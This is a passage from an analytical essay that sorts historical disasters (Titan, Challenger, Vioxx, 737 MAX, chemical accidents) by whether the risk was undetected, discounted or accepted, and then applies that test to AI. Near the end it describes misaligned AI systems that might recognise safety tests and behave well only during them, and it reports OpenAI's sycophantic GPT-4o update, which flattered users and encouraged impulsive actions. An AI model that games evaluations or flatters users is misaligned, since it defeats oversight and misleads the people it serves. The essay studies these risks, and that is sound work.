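The two American investigations describe Rush's state of mind differently. The NTSB says OceanGate was "unaware" of the damage because its analysis was flawed. The Coast Guard says Rush ignored warnings and accepted the risks, but it also blames his overconfidence. It suspects he left the engineering director's post vacant so that nobody could block dives in 2023, as the first director had in 2019.

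The risk doesn't count as undetected even if the NTSB is right, because Rush knew about the bang and the strain readings. He had often said that a hull becoming noisy after a quiet period would be an early sign of danger. OceanGate logged no acoustic incidents in 2021 and 120 per sensor in 2022.

### What Rush's presence aboard shows

The best evidence that Rush did not expect the *Titan* to implode is that he was piloting it. He had also advanced OceanGate $1.85 million over the previous year, which he had little reason to do if he thought the hull would probably collapse.

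Rush's presence aboard the *Titan* does not show that he thought the danger was negligible. Roughly one in a hundred people who climb high on Everest die there, and most climbers know it is dangerous. Rush could have believed something similar about the *Titan*. If he underestimated the risk, its safe returns would not have revealed his mistake. The second hull completed 13 dives to the wreck in 2021 and 2022. Even if each dive had carried a 1-in-50 chance of disaster, the chance of surviving all 13 would have been about 77 per cent.

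Rush also took risks he could plainly see. In July 2021 the *Titan* was stuck near the *Titanic* because its weights would not drop. The dive director told him to release the whole weight tray, but OceanGate had no spare, and losing it would have ended the season. Rush preferred to wait on the seabed for up to 24 hours until a backup system released other weights. The dive director later testified, based on what he had heard from others aboard, that Rush asked the passengers to agree because the company would otherwise go out of business. The co-pilot refused and sent a message to the surface asking for a plane ticket home. After three and a half hours, the crew got the tray's hydraulic pump to release enough of the weights to bring the *Titan* up.

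This was an accepted risk, though a different one from the implosion. Rush knew he was stuck at the bottom of the ocean and chose to stay longer for the business. So his willingness to share the passengers' danger is good evidence that he did not expect to die, but weaker evidence that he believed his own assurances about safety.

On balance, the implosion was a discounted risk. Rush fired critics and misled customers, but that doesn't show he knew the critics were right, because he would have done the same if he thought they were timid people about to ruin his company. His handling of the first hull fits this reading, since he resisted the evidence for as long as he could and replaced the hull when a test left him little choice. This doesn't make his belief reasonable. The Coast Guard said that if he had survived, it would have recommended referring him to prosecutors for possible manslaughter.

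### What the passengers had agreed to

The Maritime Executive reports that passengers paid between $125,000 and $250,000 each. They signed waivers that called the *Titan* experimental and listed death as a possible outcome, so they knew in general terms that the dive was dangerous. But OceanGate usually went through the terms with them only after they had paid and travelled to the port, when it was hard to back out.

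The waivers were also a poor guide to what OceanGate knew. The company overstated the *Titan*'s safety margins and counted 49 dives by the scrapped hull in its record. The second hull had made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before OceanGate began taking paying passengers into deep water. A passenger on dive 80 testified that, as he understood it, an inspection had found "no damage". Nobody had told passengers that the hull had probably begun to come apart, so they could not have accepted that risk, even if they accepted the risk of an experimental craft.

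### Rare, or well hidden?

Neither case is an example of a decision-maker who thought disaster was likely and carried on. Such people may be rare. A disaster usually costs a company far more than a delay, and Rush himself died on the Titan. Someone who expects a disaster therefore normally has a strong selfish reason to stop, and those who do stop rarely appear in accident reports.

Some concealment is likely too. People who knowingly risk other people's lives seldom write it down, and afterwards they have strong reason to say they were mistaken. Ford's 1971 report became public because injured people sued. OceanGate's maintenance records refer to 12 incident reports that the company could not produce for investigators. But hidden evidence would not necessarily be damning. For years people read the Pinto memorandum as a confession to something it did not discuss.

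Accepted risk is easier to find when the expected harm is small or spread over many people. Ford's managers could put a price on a two-year delay because they expected a few extra deaths among millions of drivers, not a catastrophe that would destroy the company. When the possible harm is much worse, people may be more comfortable not finding out. After dive 80, OceanGate could have plotted data it already had against depth and learned that its hull had changed.

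## How often each route occurs, and what the counts can show

Few decision-makers in the famous cases seem to have expected a disaster and carried on. The exact count depends on which decision is used to sort each case. The table follows the baseline rule, sorting each case by the last decision that could have prevented the harm.

| Case | Hazard | Last preventable decision | Route | Confidence |
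|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Elba, 1954 | Metal fatigue in the cabin | Keep flying after the 1953 cabin test | Undetected | High |
| Comet, Naples, 1954 | Unexplained break-up in flight | Resume flights in March 1954 | Discounted | Medium: nobody had yet identified fatigue |
| Thalidomide, birth defects | Damage to embryos | Keep selling until November 1961 | Undetected | Medium: when Grünenthal learned of it is disputed |
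| Thalidomide, nerve damage | Damage to adults' nerves | Keep selling after the first reports | Discounted | Medium: some labels mentioned it |
| *Challenger*, 1986 | Booster seals failing in the cold | Launch after the teleconference | Discounted | Medium: Thiokol's managers came close to accepting it |
| *Columbia*, 2003 | Foam hitting the wing | Turn down photographs of the wing | Discounted | High |
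| Vioxx | Heart attacks | Keep selling until September 2004 | Discounted | Low: Merck had worrying figures by late 2001 |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Oil and gas leaking past bad cement | Carry on after the pressure test | Discounted | High |
| 737 MAX, Lion Air, 2018 | MCAS acting on one bad sensor | Leave MCAS alone in June 2016 | Discounted | Medium: some senior people lacked key facts |
| 737 MAX, Ethiopian, 2019 | The same | Keep the MAX flying after the first crash | Discounted | Medium: the FAA had predicted more crashes |
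| Ford Pinto | Fuel tank leaking when hit from behind | Delay the fixes in 1971 | Accepted | Low: Ford may have thought the car no worse than its rivals |
| *Titan*, 2023 | Carbon-fibre hull coming apart | Dive again without inspecting the hull | Discounted | Medium: Rush knowingly took other risks |

Nine of the twelve cases are discounted risks, two are undetected and one is accepted. The labels for Vioxx (discounted) and the Pinto (accepted) are low-confidence, but swapping them would not change the totals. The sorting rule matters more, because sorting by the first release would turn several of the discounted risks into undetected ones.

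These totals are a poor guide to how often each route occurs in general. Even if the twelve cases were a random sample of disasters, the true share of discounted risks could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent. The sample is not random, though. It covers only eight technologies, and the cases are famous partly because lawsuits and public inquiries revealed so many internal documents. An accident that nobody could have foreseen gives lawyers and journalists less material, so undetected risks are probably under-represented.

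### Hazards that were in the handbook

Larger collections of accidents depend less on which accidents became famous. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers accidents in which chemicals reacted out of control, for example because someone mixed the wrong two or overheated one. The Board searched more than 40 sources and found 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001, which killed 108 people in total. In over 90 per cent of the incidents, the hazard was already documented in literature available to the industry.

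People have overstated this finding. OSHA's *CSB Study & Report*, a slide from the federal workplace safety agency, says that in over 90 per cent of cases "the information necessary to have prevented the incident" was public. But preventing an incident can also require knowing details of the site that no handbook contains. A handbook can include a warning that a chemical explodes when heated, but not that a particular pipe runs too close to a particular pallet.

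The 90 per cent figure is also a little puzzling. The Board gives it as a share of all 167 incidents, which means at least 151. But the Board could not determine the type of reaction in 23 per cent of the 167, which leaves only about 129. It must therefore have counted 20 or more incidents as involving documented hazards without knowing what kind of reaction had occurred. It may have known which chemicals were present and found their dangers listed. That would be reasonable, but it would make the figure less precise than it appears.

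Information about causes was available for only 37 of the incidents. The hazard was previously unknown in just one of these. Companies had failed to identify the hazard properly in 9 and had evaluated it badly in 16, though an incident could have several causes. This is the best evidence in the study that new hazards were rare, but the sample is small and probably consists of accidents that somebody had found worth investigating.

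A documented hazard can still be an undetected risk if the evidence never reaches the decision-makers, for instance because it is only in a book that nobody at the plant has opened. In March 2001 workers at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Georgia tried to open a waste tank. The plastic inside had hardened around the walls and blocked the vents, while the hot core kept decomposing and giving off gas. The tank burst open, killing three people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company did not know its plastic could react this way, because it had not looked hard enough when it developed the process.

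Some managers who did look would have been reassured. About 60 per cent of the 167 incidents involved chemicals that the standard American fire-safety ratings left out or listed as having no special instability hazard. The ratings are meant for firefighters in emergencies and mostly describe a chemical by itself, not what it does when mixed with another. But the workplace safety agency had used them to decide which reactive chemicals to regulate.

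The explosion at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania in 1999 looks more like a discounted risk. The company was making its first full-scale batch of hydroxylamine, which can explode at concentrations of about 85 per cent. The last concentration measured before the explosion was 86 per cent. According to the Board, the hazard was known but the company had not evaluated it properly. Five people died, one of them at a neighbouring business.

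Structural engineering seems to show a similar gap between what the profession knows and what individual engineers know. In a Swiss study of 800 structural failures, summarised by OH CR4P! Blog, insufficient knowledge accounted for 36 per cent of the failures where engineers were at fault, and an "objectively unknown situation" for only 7 per cent. A blog's summary is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because people have been building for a long time.

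Chemical plants and buildings are mature technologies, which limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. A chemist can look up whether a compound has already exploded in another factory, but De Havilland had no comparable record for jet airliners. New hazards are presumably more common in new technologies, though we can't tell from either study how much more common.

### How long dangerous drugs stay on sale

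Studies of drugs are useful because they can date both the first sign of harm and the decision to act. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) compared three dates for each medicine: its launch, the first report of the side effect that led to its withdrawal, and its first withdrawal in any country.

| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
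|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(The first two medians do not add up to the third, because each describes the middle drug in a different ranking.)

A typical dangerous drug therefore spent several years as an undetected risk and then several more on sale after somebody had reported the problem. The main exception is a drug whose maker had unpublished evidence of its own, as Merck did with Vioxx. Side effects were reported sooner in newer drugs, but the time from report to withdrawal did not consistently shorten among drugs launched after 1960. Drugs whose side effects were reported early did not leave the market any faster afterwards.

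Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, found 95 medicines withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. The best-known result is that 38 of the 81 medicines launched after 1950 (47 per cent) stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death. Another 31 were withdrawn within a year. The delay had not shortened in 60 years.

A delay of two years does not prove that anybody ignored a warning. In 79 of the 95 cases the evidence came from case reports, in which a doctor describes what happened to one patient or a few. A sick patient may die soon after taking a drug that did not cause the death. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a follow-up of 63 suspected side effects published as case reports in five medical journals in 1997. Nobody had investigated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. A regulator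 with a single case report may therefore be right to wait, but waiting does little good unless someone investigates the report.

Countries can also disagree about the same evidence. The first reported death from metamizole, a painkiller, was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label. Some of those regulators presumably discounted the risk and others accepted it because they thought the drug was worth having, but the dates do not show which regulators did which.

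### Were the hazards "well-known beforehand"?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the much broader claim that the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger* were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon" for social, political and economic reasons. They say people wrongly regard these disasters as freak accidents, and they want AI developers to learn from them.

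In ten of the twelve cases in the table, some evidence of the danger had reached the decision-makers, so the claim that the dangers were known is roughly right in that sense. It is wrong if "known" means that the decision-makers believed the evidence. Thiokol's engineers feared for *Challenger*'s crew, but NASA's Mulloy seems to have thought the seals would hold. Calling the hazard well known leaves out this disagreement, which allowed the launch to go ahead.

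Kroll and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a count, and the examples vary a lot. One of the best is Silicon Valley Bank, whose own risk department found that a rise in interest rates would hurt it badly. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and collapsed about two and a half years later after rates rose. That risk was at least discounted. But Kroll and colleagues also describe an American health-care algorithm that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. It underestimated Black patients' needs because less money had been spent on them than on other patients with the same conditions. The developers had worried about bias and still missed this, so the risk was undetected. At Chernobyl, too, the night shift did not recognise the reactor's dangerous state.

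Often some people knew of the danger, but the people who needed to know did not. *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission* (Chernov, 2015), a doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, examines 45 disasters of this kind. At Chernobyl, the reactor's designers had kept its defects secret from Soviet leaders, and the operators did not hear about smaller accidents at other plants.

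Chernov became interested in the subject after training managers at RusHydro, Russia's largest power company, in 2007. One of them admitted privately that headquarters used the company's security service to check on its own power stations, because station managers preferred to send reassuring reports. In August 2009 a turbine at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower station broke loose, flooded the turbine hall and killed 75 workers. The station's managers had known about abnormal vibrations for months without telling headquarters, and the security service had missed them. The same fault had caused an accident at another Soviet station in 1983, but the ministry had not shared the news widely.

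The risk was undetected at RusHydro's headquarters but probably discounted by the station's managers, since the industry had come to regard small vibrations as normal. Chernov found more than 30 recurring reasons why people don't pass on bad news, including fear of looking incompetent and too many false alarms. But the thesis can't show how common the problem is, because Chernov chose disasters in which poor communication had played a dominant part.

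### Why disasters seem full of warnings

Most studies so far start with something that went wrong and look backwards, which can make warnings seem much more informative than they were. Suppose 80 of 100 projects produce a warning at some point, and ten end in disaster, including nine that had warnings. Someone who studied only the disasters would miss the 71 projects that had warnings but didn't end in disaster.

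| | Disaster | No disaster | Share ending in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 71 | 11% |
| No warning | 1 | 19 | 5% |

A manager who received a warning faced only an 11 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 5 per cent for a manager who didn't. Stopping every project with a warning would have prevented nine disasters, but it would also have halted 71 projects that would have been fine. Somebody who studied only the disasters would not see those 71 projects. They would find warnings in 90 per cent of the disasters and might conclude that the managers had been reckless.

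Now suppose that only 20 of the 100 projects had warnings, again including nine of the ten disasters. The warned projects would fail 45 per cent of the time and the others about 1 per cent of the time, so ignoring a warning would be far harder to defend. The ten disasters would look the same as before. We can't tell the two cases apart without knowing how many successful projects also had warnings, and almost nobody collects that information.

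Warnings in the first world can still be worth acting on. An 11 per cent chance of disaster is very high if the disaster would kill hundreds of people, and most warnings call only for another test or a short delay. Preventing one disaster could be well worth about eight unnecessary delays, but that depends on the expense and harm the delays cause, which are harder to establish than whether someone gave a written warning.

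Knief's slides *Man-Made Catastrophes and Lessons for Risk-Based Decision Making* (2016) score Bhopal, *Challenger*, Chernobyl and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident against eleven organisational failings listed by the risk analyst E. L. Zebroski. The failings include discouraging dissent and putting output before safety. All 44 boxes have a cross, though three of the crosses are in brackets. Knief concludes that an organisation with many of these failings is very likely to have a catastrophe. That may be true, but the table includes no organisations that avoided one, and many safe companies might also have nine or ten of the failings. The Rogers Commission avoided this mistake when it studied temperature and seal damage, because it included the shuttle flights with no seal damage.

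Investigators also search much harder for warnings after a disaster than anyone does after a success. They can demand emails, question staff under oath and read tens of thousands of pages, and in a large organisation they will nearly always find something. If, to take invented numbers, each of 200 engineers independently had a 2 per cent chance of writing a worried memo about a part, the chance of at least one such memo would be about 98 per cent, whether or not the part was dangerous. The existence of a warning therefore matters less than how specific it was and who wrote it. Boisjoly was a seal specialist writing about a particular joint, and he had seen the damage himself.

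A third problem is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in experiments published in 1975. In one, people read an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Fischhoff told some groups how the war had ended, giving each a different ending. He then asked everyone how likely each outcome would have seemed without that knowledge. Readers given no ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. People also rated the facts that fitted their ending as more relevant than other readers did.

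An accident investigator is in the same position as the readers who knew the ending. Hindsight can make a memo written before the accident look more decisive than it did at the time. It makes undetected risks look discounted, because vague unease starts to look like specific evidence, and discounted risks look accepted, because a sincere mistake starts to look like a lie. Concealment has the opposite effect, making accepted risks look discounted. These errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

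### Averted disasters and false alarms

One partial remedy is to look for cases where people believed a warning and acted on it, such as Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide. Another case is the Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in New York that stands on tall columns under the middle of each side instead of at the corners. In 1978, a year after it opened, its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, recalculated the effect of diagonal winds and found that they would strain the frame more than he had allowed for. The builders had also bolted joints that he had expected them to weld. He estimated that if a power cut disabled the device that damped the tower's swaying, a storm strong enough to bring the building down would occur about once every 16 years.

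LeMessurier told the owners of the Citicorp Center, and welders spent the next few months reinforcing its joints at night. Under the sorting test, the evidence existed, reached the decision-makers and convinced them. But they kept the building open during the repairs without telling the people who worked there. If a hurricane had knocked it down that August, investigators would have found LeMessurier's calculations, and the building might now be the standard example of an accepted risk.

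The public did not learn of the danger until 1995. Other companies may have fixed equally serious faults without telling anyone, so we can't estimate how often warnings work by counting the successes we know about. It is also hard to be sure that a repair prevented a disaster, because once the fault is fixed, we can't find out whether it would have caused one.

False alarms are the other missing group. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, in *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths*, looked for them among 83 medicines and judged the withdrawal justified in 80. But they mainly assessed whether a milder step, such as a warning on the label, would have protected patients, not whether the drug had caused the deaths. Researchers studied that question for 57 of the drugs, in some cases before the withdrawal, and found evidence of a link for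 52. Onakpoya and colleagues found no such study for the other 26. Regulators seem to have been right in most of the cases that anyone checked, but these cases include only alarms convincing enough to remove a drug from sale.

In a wider study, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment and concluded that only four were in fact false alarms. The European Environment Agency published the study in 2013 in the second volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. One of the four was the swine flu alarm of 1976, which led the United States to run a vaccination campaign against an epidemic that never came. In many of the other cases, the danger had turned out to be real or scientists were still debating it.

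Their result is good evidence against the idea that regulators constantly overreact to imaginary dangers. It is much less relevant to the 71 projects in the example above that succeeded despite warnings, because Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only if the authorities had acted on it. Inside a company, managers probably ignore most mistaken warnings, and nothing happens. To learn how often worried engineers are right, somebody would have to record their worries as they arise, across many projects, and then see how the projects turn out.

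## Where the three-way classification breaks down

To use any of the three labels, we have to assume that one group of people made one decision about one hazard, and that they either believed the hazard was real or didn't. Real organisations are more complicated, and in half of the twelve cases a different but reasonable sorting rule would have given a different label.

### Organisations without a single mind

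Engineers often know things that executives don't, as when Michael Teal approved the 737 MAX's MCAS software without knowing that it relied on one sensor. Carlsmith treats the people deciding on an AI release as unified, but only for simplicity. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, also simplifies by allowing a corporation to count as a "person".

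Part of the problem is what Diane Vaughan calls *structural secrecy*. In *System Effects* she uses the term for the way an organisation's structure, and its reliance on others for information, hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even when nobody conceals anything. NASA reviewed every shuttle launch at four levels, and the reviews were adversarial and open to all. But senior people depended on the project groups for engineering information, so each level built on the previous level's conclusion that the damage was safe. NASA's own safety staff could not run tests to challenge that conclusion, and an independent outside panel visited only occasionally.

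Vaughan says that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring and foam problems. That seems roughly right about the history of damage, though Thiokol's objection the night before the *Challenger* launch never reached the two most senior managers. Her argument makes it harder to say whether evidence "reached" the decision-makers, because evidence can arrive with the alarming part already explained away. Marshall's briefing to headquarters about the January 1985 flight left out temperature. It seems fairest to count evidence as having reached someone only if they could have seen the danger from what they received.

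### How sure is sure enough?

Belief comes in degrees, so the line between discounted and accepted risk depends on a probability threshold that somebody has to choose. The FAA's estimate after the Lion Air crash implied roughly a 1-in-130 chance of another crash by the date of the Ethiopian one. If its officials believed that figure, they discounted the risk under a threshold of 1 in 100 but accepted it under a threshold of 1 in 200. The threshold should presumably also depend on the harm, since a 1 per cent chance of losing an airliner matters far more than a 1 per cent chance of a blown fuse.

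Lawyers have long worked on this problem without settling on a number. Under the *Model Penal Code*, people cause a result *knowingly* if they are aware that it is practically certain. They cause it *recklessly* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a law modelled on the Code, says it is impossible to define precisely which risks count. A surgeon, for instance, may have a good reason to take a substantial risk.

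Recklessness in this sense is accepted risk plus a judgement that the risk wasn't worth taking. This definition is narrower than the one Judge Barbier applied to BP, which also covered people who failed to realise how great an obvious danger was.

The Code's categories are hard to apply when a company sells millions of copies of a product. If Ford's managers believed their crash tests, they could be practically certain that somebody would burn to death in a Pinto and still think the risk to any one driver was very low. Whether they caused deaths knowingly depends on whether we consider the whole fleet or a single car.

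Official language also blurs the categories. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote of a "pattern of acceptance" towards foam at NASA, although the managers concerned mostly thought foam was harmless, which would make the risk discounted rather than accepted.

### Several hazards and several decisions

Stockton Rush accepted the risk of staying on the seabed in 2021 to save OceanGate's season, but he discounted the risk that the *Titan*'s hull would collapse. The easy remedy is to label each hazard and each decision separately, as the tally does for thalidomide's two hazards and the two MAX crashes.

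A disaster's category can depend on how we describe the hazard, and the right description is harder to choose. The Comet crash near Naples was a discounted risk if the hazard was an unexplained break-up, but an undetected one if it was metal fatigue. Almost any disaster counts as undetected if we describe its cause narrowly enough, because hardly anyone predicts the exact failure, and almost any risk counts as accepted if the description is as broad as "new aircraft sometimes crash". A sensible compromise is to use the broadest description that would still have given the decision-makers a reason to treat this technology differently. For the Comet, that description is "this model may break up in good weather", which was reason enough to keep the aircraft on the ground in March 1954, so the Naples crash counts as a discounted risk.

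### Choosing not to find out

After the bang on dive 80, OceanGate did not remove the *Titan*'s lining to inspect the hull from inside. People who avoid looking end up with less evidence, so the sorting test understates their responsibility. Managers who avoided all evidence would be put in the undetected category along with de Havilland, which did look for dangers.

Criminal law deals with such people through the doctrine of *wilful blindness*. The main American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. The French company SEB had a US patent on a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one locally that had no US patent markings and copied everything except its appearance. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied SEB's fryer.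 He didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter.

Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent. The court ruled against it by eight votes to one, and said that wilful blindness has two requirements:

- The person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists.
- The person must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The U.S. Supreme Court found this test too loose, since a merely reckless person also knows of a risk. But it thought the jury had enough evidence to find wilful blindness. It could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

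Few of the people in the twelve cases clearly meet this standard. Rush passed up a cheap inspection, but he may really have thought the bang came from the frame, and the *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge unless the person actually believes the fact is false. NASA's management perhaps came closer if, as Jones argues, it stopped producing risk estimates during the Apollo programme, but the managers who later ran the shuttle could stay ignorant without doing anything deliberate.

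Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in his dissent that wilful blindness is not knowledge. He also doubted that it is always as bad as knowledge, and suggested that this may depend on why someone stays ignorant. He gave the example of a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying. This is a good objection to treating the two as the same in law, but a study of disasters can record that the decision-makers could have looked, what looking would have required of them, and why they didn't.

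### When harmless faults combine

People can accept a general risk without knowing what will cause the harm. Most of the engineers Richard Feynman asked estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 per flight, though they could not have said which part would fail. They were about right, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. At 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 100 flights is about 63 per cent. A manager who believed that figure and kept approving flights had accepted the risk of losing a shuttle, even if that manager thought foam was harmless.

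In some systems, the particular cause of an accident may be impossible to identify beforehand. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, describes systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. They are complex because their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, as can happen when a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one. They are tightly coupled because there is so little slack that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. In such systems, small faults will occasionally combine to defeat every safeguard, causing what Perrow calls a *normal accident*. These accidents may be very rare, but they are an inescapable part of the system.

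Perrow developed the theory from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Four things failed, one of them a newly installed safety device. The other three failures had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor's core melted.

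A manager who had dismissed any one of these faults as minor would have been right. The combination was an undetected risk, and more testing might not have found it, because a plant with 1,000 parts has about 41 billion possible combinations of four failures. But Perrow thinks that we can tell which kinds of system are prone to such accidents, and that we should abandon, scale back or redesign the most dangerous ones. Someone who agrees with him and builds one anyway has accepted the risk of an accident without knowing which combination of failures would cause it, so the risk is both undetected and accepted.

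This problem affects the historical tally less than it might seem to, because none of the twelve cases is clearly a normal accident. Perrow says that preventable failures of single components are far more common than normal accidents, and that Chernobyl, Bhopal and *Challenger* were not normal accidents because people made large, avoidable mistakes.

### Deciders and risk-bearers

Merck's managers decided to keep selling Vioxx, but patients had the heart attacks. "Accepted" is a slightly misleading word for such decisions because it suggests people risking only their own lives, when a company may be accepting a risk on behalf of people who have never heard of it.

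Perrow calls one version of this the "socialization of risk". A large reinsurance company, which insures other insurers, found that it earned more from moving premiums between currencies than from insurance. It hired more traders, cut its property inspectors, and encouraged the rest to accept overly risky buildings, because more premiums meant more money to trade. Losses rose, but the trading profits more than covered them, while the public suffered the extra fires and explosions.

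Decision-makers may take serious risks even when they share the danger. Carlsmith notes that many people have risked their lives for power, glory, a cause or a scientific discovery, and thinks some AI developers might knowingly accept a real risk of their own deaths. They would also be accepting that risk for everyone else, including future generations.

### Hazards that conceal themselves

A capable misaligned AI system might try to appear safer than it is, unlike the metal fatigue in de Havilland's aircraft. Carlsmith thinks the closest comparison may be computer security, where defenders also face an adversary.

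A simple system can pass a safety test for the wrong reasons without planning anything. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria on simulated organisms that copied themselves and evolved. To stop them from reproducing faster and faster, Ofria measured each new mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" until it was over. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them still passed and then reproduced faster outside the test.

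The Comet's test cabin also gave a falsely reassuring result, but accidentally, because of how de Havilland had used it. Ofria's organisms, in contrast, adapted to the test, even after it was improved.

Concealment can make a clean test result worthless. Suppose 20 per cent of systems are misaligned, and a test catches 90 per cent of them while passing every safe one. A system that passes then has only about a 2 per cent chance of being misaligned. If misaligned systems can recognise the test and behave well during it, they all pass, and the chance that a passing system is misaligned is still 20 per cent.

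Under the sorting test, a developer who relied on that clean result would face an undetected risk, because there was no specific evidence of misalignment. That seems fair if nobody had reason to suspect that the system could recognise tests. Once someone has shown that it can, a developer who still treats a clean result as proof of safety is discounting the risk. Having caught weaker systems cheating is not much reassurance either, since, as Carlsmith says, detecting your children's lies is different from detecting those of adults much smarter than you.

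### The tally under two other rules

The baseline tally classified each disaster by what the decision-makers believed at the last chance to prevent it. Two other rules are about as reasonable. One uses what the decision-makers believed when the technology first went into use. The other still uses the last chance to prevent the disaster but counts what anyone in the organisations involved believed, so a risk is accepted if any of their staff believed it was real and serious and the work went ahead anyway. Six of the twelve labels change under at least one of these rules.

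| Case | Baseline | First release | Anyone's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, Naples | Discounted | Undetected | Discounted |
| Thalidomide, nerve damage | Discounted | Undetected | Discounted |
| *Challenger* | Discounted | Discounted | Accepted |
| *Columbia* | Discounted | Undetected | Discounted |
| Vioxx | Discounted | Undetected | Accepted |
| Deepwater Horizon | Discounted | Undetected | Discounted |
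| Totals for all twelve cases | 2 undetected, 9 discounted, 1 accepted | 7 undetected, 4 discounted, 1 accepted | 2 undetected, 7 discounted, 3 accepted |

Vioxx gets all three labels, the last because Merck's head of research may have believed that the drug caused heart attacks.

Several other entries are debatable. *Challenger* counts as discounted at first release because Marshall's engineers had warned about the booster joint in 1977, but nobody had yet connected the danger with cold. A well has no obvious release date, so the table dates *Deepwater Horizon* from the start of drilling. If strong worry counted as belief, *Columbia* and the *Titan* would also become accepted under the last rule, which would make five risks accepted and five discounted.

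The "anyone" rule is flawed whether or not it counts former staff. David Lochridge testified that he knew the *Titan*'s first hull would fail, but OceanGate had fired him years before the implosion. If the rule excludes former staff, a company can improve its label by firing people who see the danger, but including them would make almost any disaster at a large organisation an accepted risk, since somebody was usually worried.

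The finding that most of the risks were discounted therefore depends on the choice of rule. The people in charge mostly had no specific evidence of the danger when these technologies first came into use, but they usually had it by the last chance to prevent the disaster. Accepted risks are not a majority under any of the rules.

### A record with four parts

A better approach is to replace the single label with a short record of who knew about the danger, when, how confident they were, and who bore the risk.

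| Case | Who knew | When | How confidently | Who bore the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger* | Thiokol's engineers and managers, and Marshall's booster managers | The joint from 1977, the effect of cold from 1985 | Engineers feared a disaster but could not put a number on it; managers thought the seals would hold | The crew |
| Vioxx | Merck's researchers and managers, and in part the FDA | The heart attacks from March 2000, the extra deaths from April 2001 | The head of research thought the heart problems were real; the company publicly called the drug safe for the heart | Patients, few of whom knew of the dispute |
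| *Titan* | Rush and his director of engineering | From the bang in July 2022 | Rush blamed the frame; the director wanted an inspection | Rush and his passengers, whom nobody had told of the probable damage |

Confidence is the hardest entry to fill in, and it should come from documents written before the accident, because assessments can change afterwards. Perrow describes a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that federal safety inspectors declared very safe. Shortly afterwards it leaked toxic gas, and about 100 people needed hospital treatment. The inspectors then returned and called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

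Such records are harder to count than labels, and two researchers could fill them in differently, but they could at least see where they disagreed. If one calls *Challenger* an accepted risk and the other calls it a discounted one, they may agree on every fact but be thinking of different people.

The three labels are still useful for describing one person's decision about one hazard. For example, evidence could support or refute the claim that Mulloy discounted the risk from cold on 27 January 1986. The label also helps identify what might have changed his decision. Mulloy already had the engineers' warning, so another one would probably have done little unless it changed his mind about whether damaged seals would hold.

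## Recent AI incidents sorted by the same test

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of incidents involving their own AI systems. The accounts include some of what staff had noticed beforehand, so we can ask the same four questions about these incidents as about the twelve disasters.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

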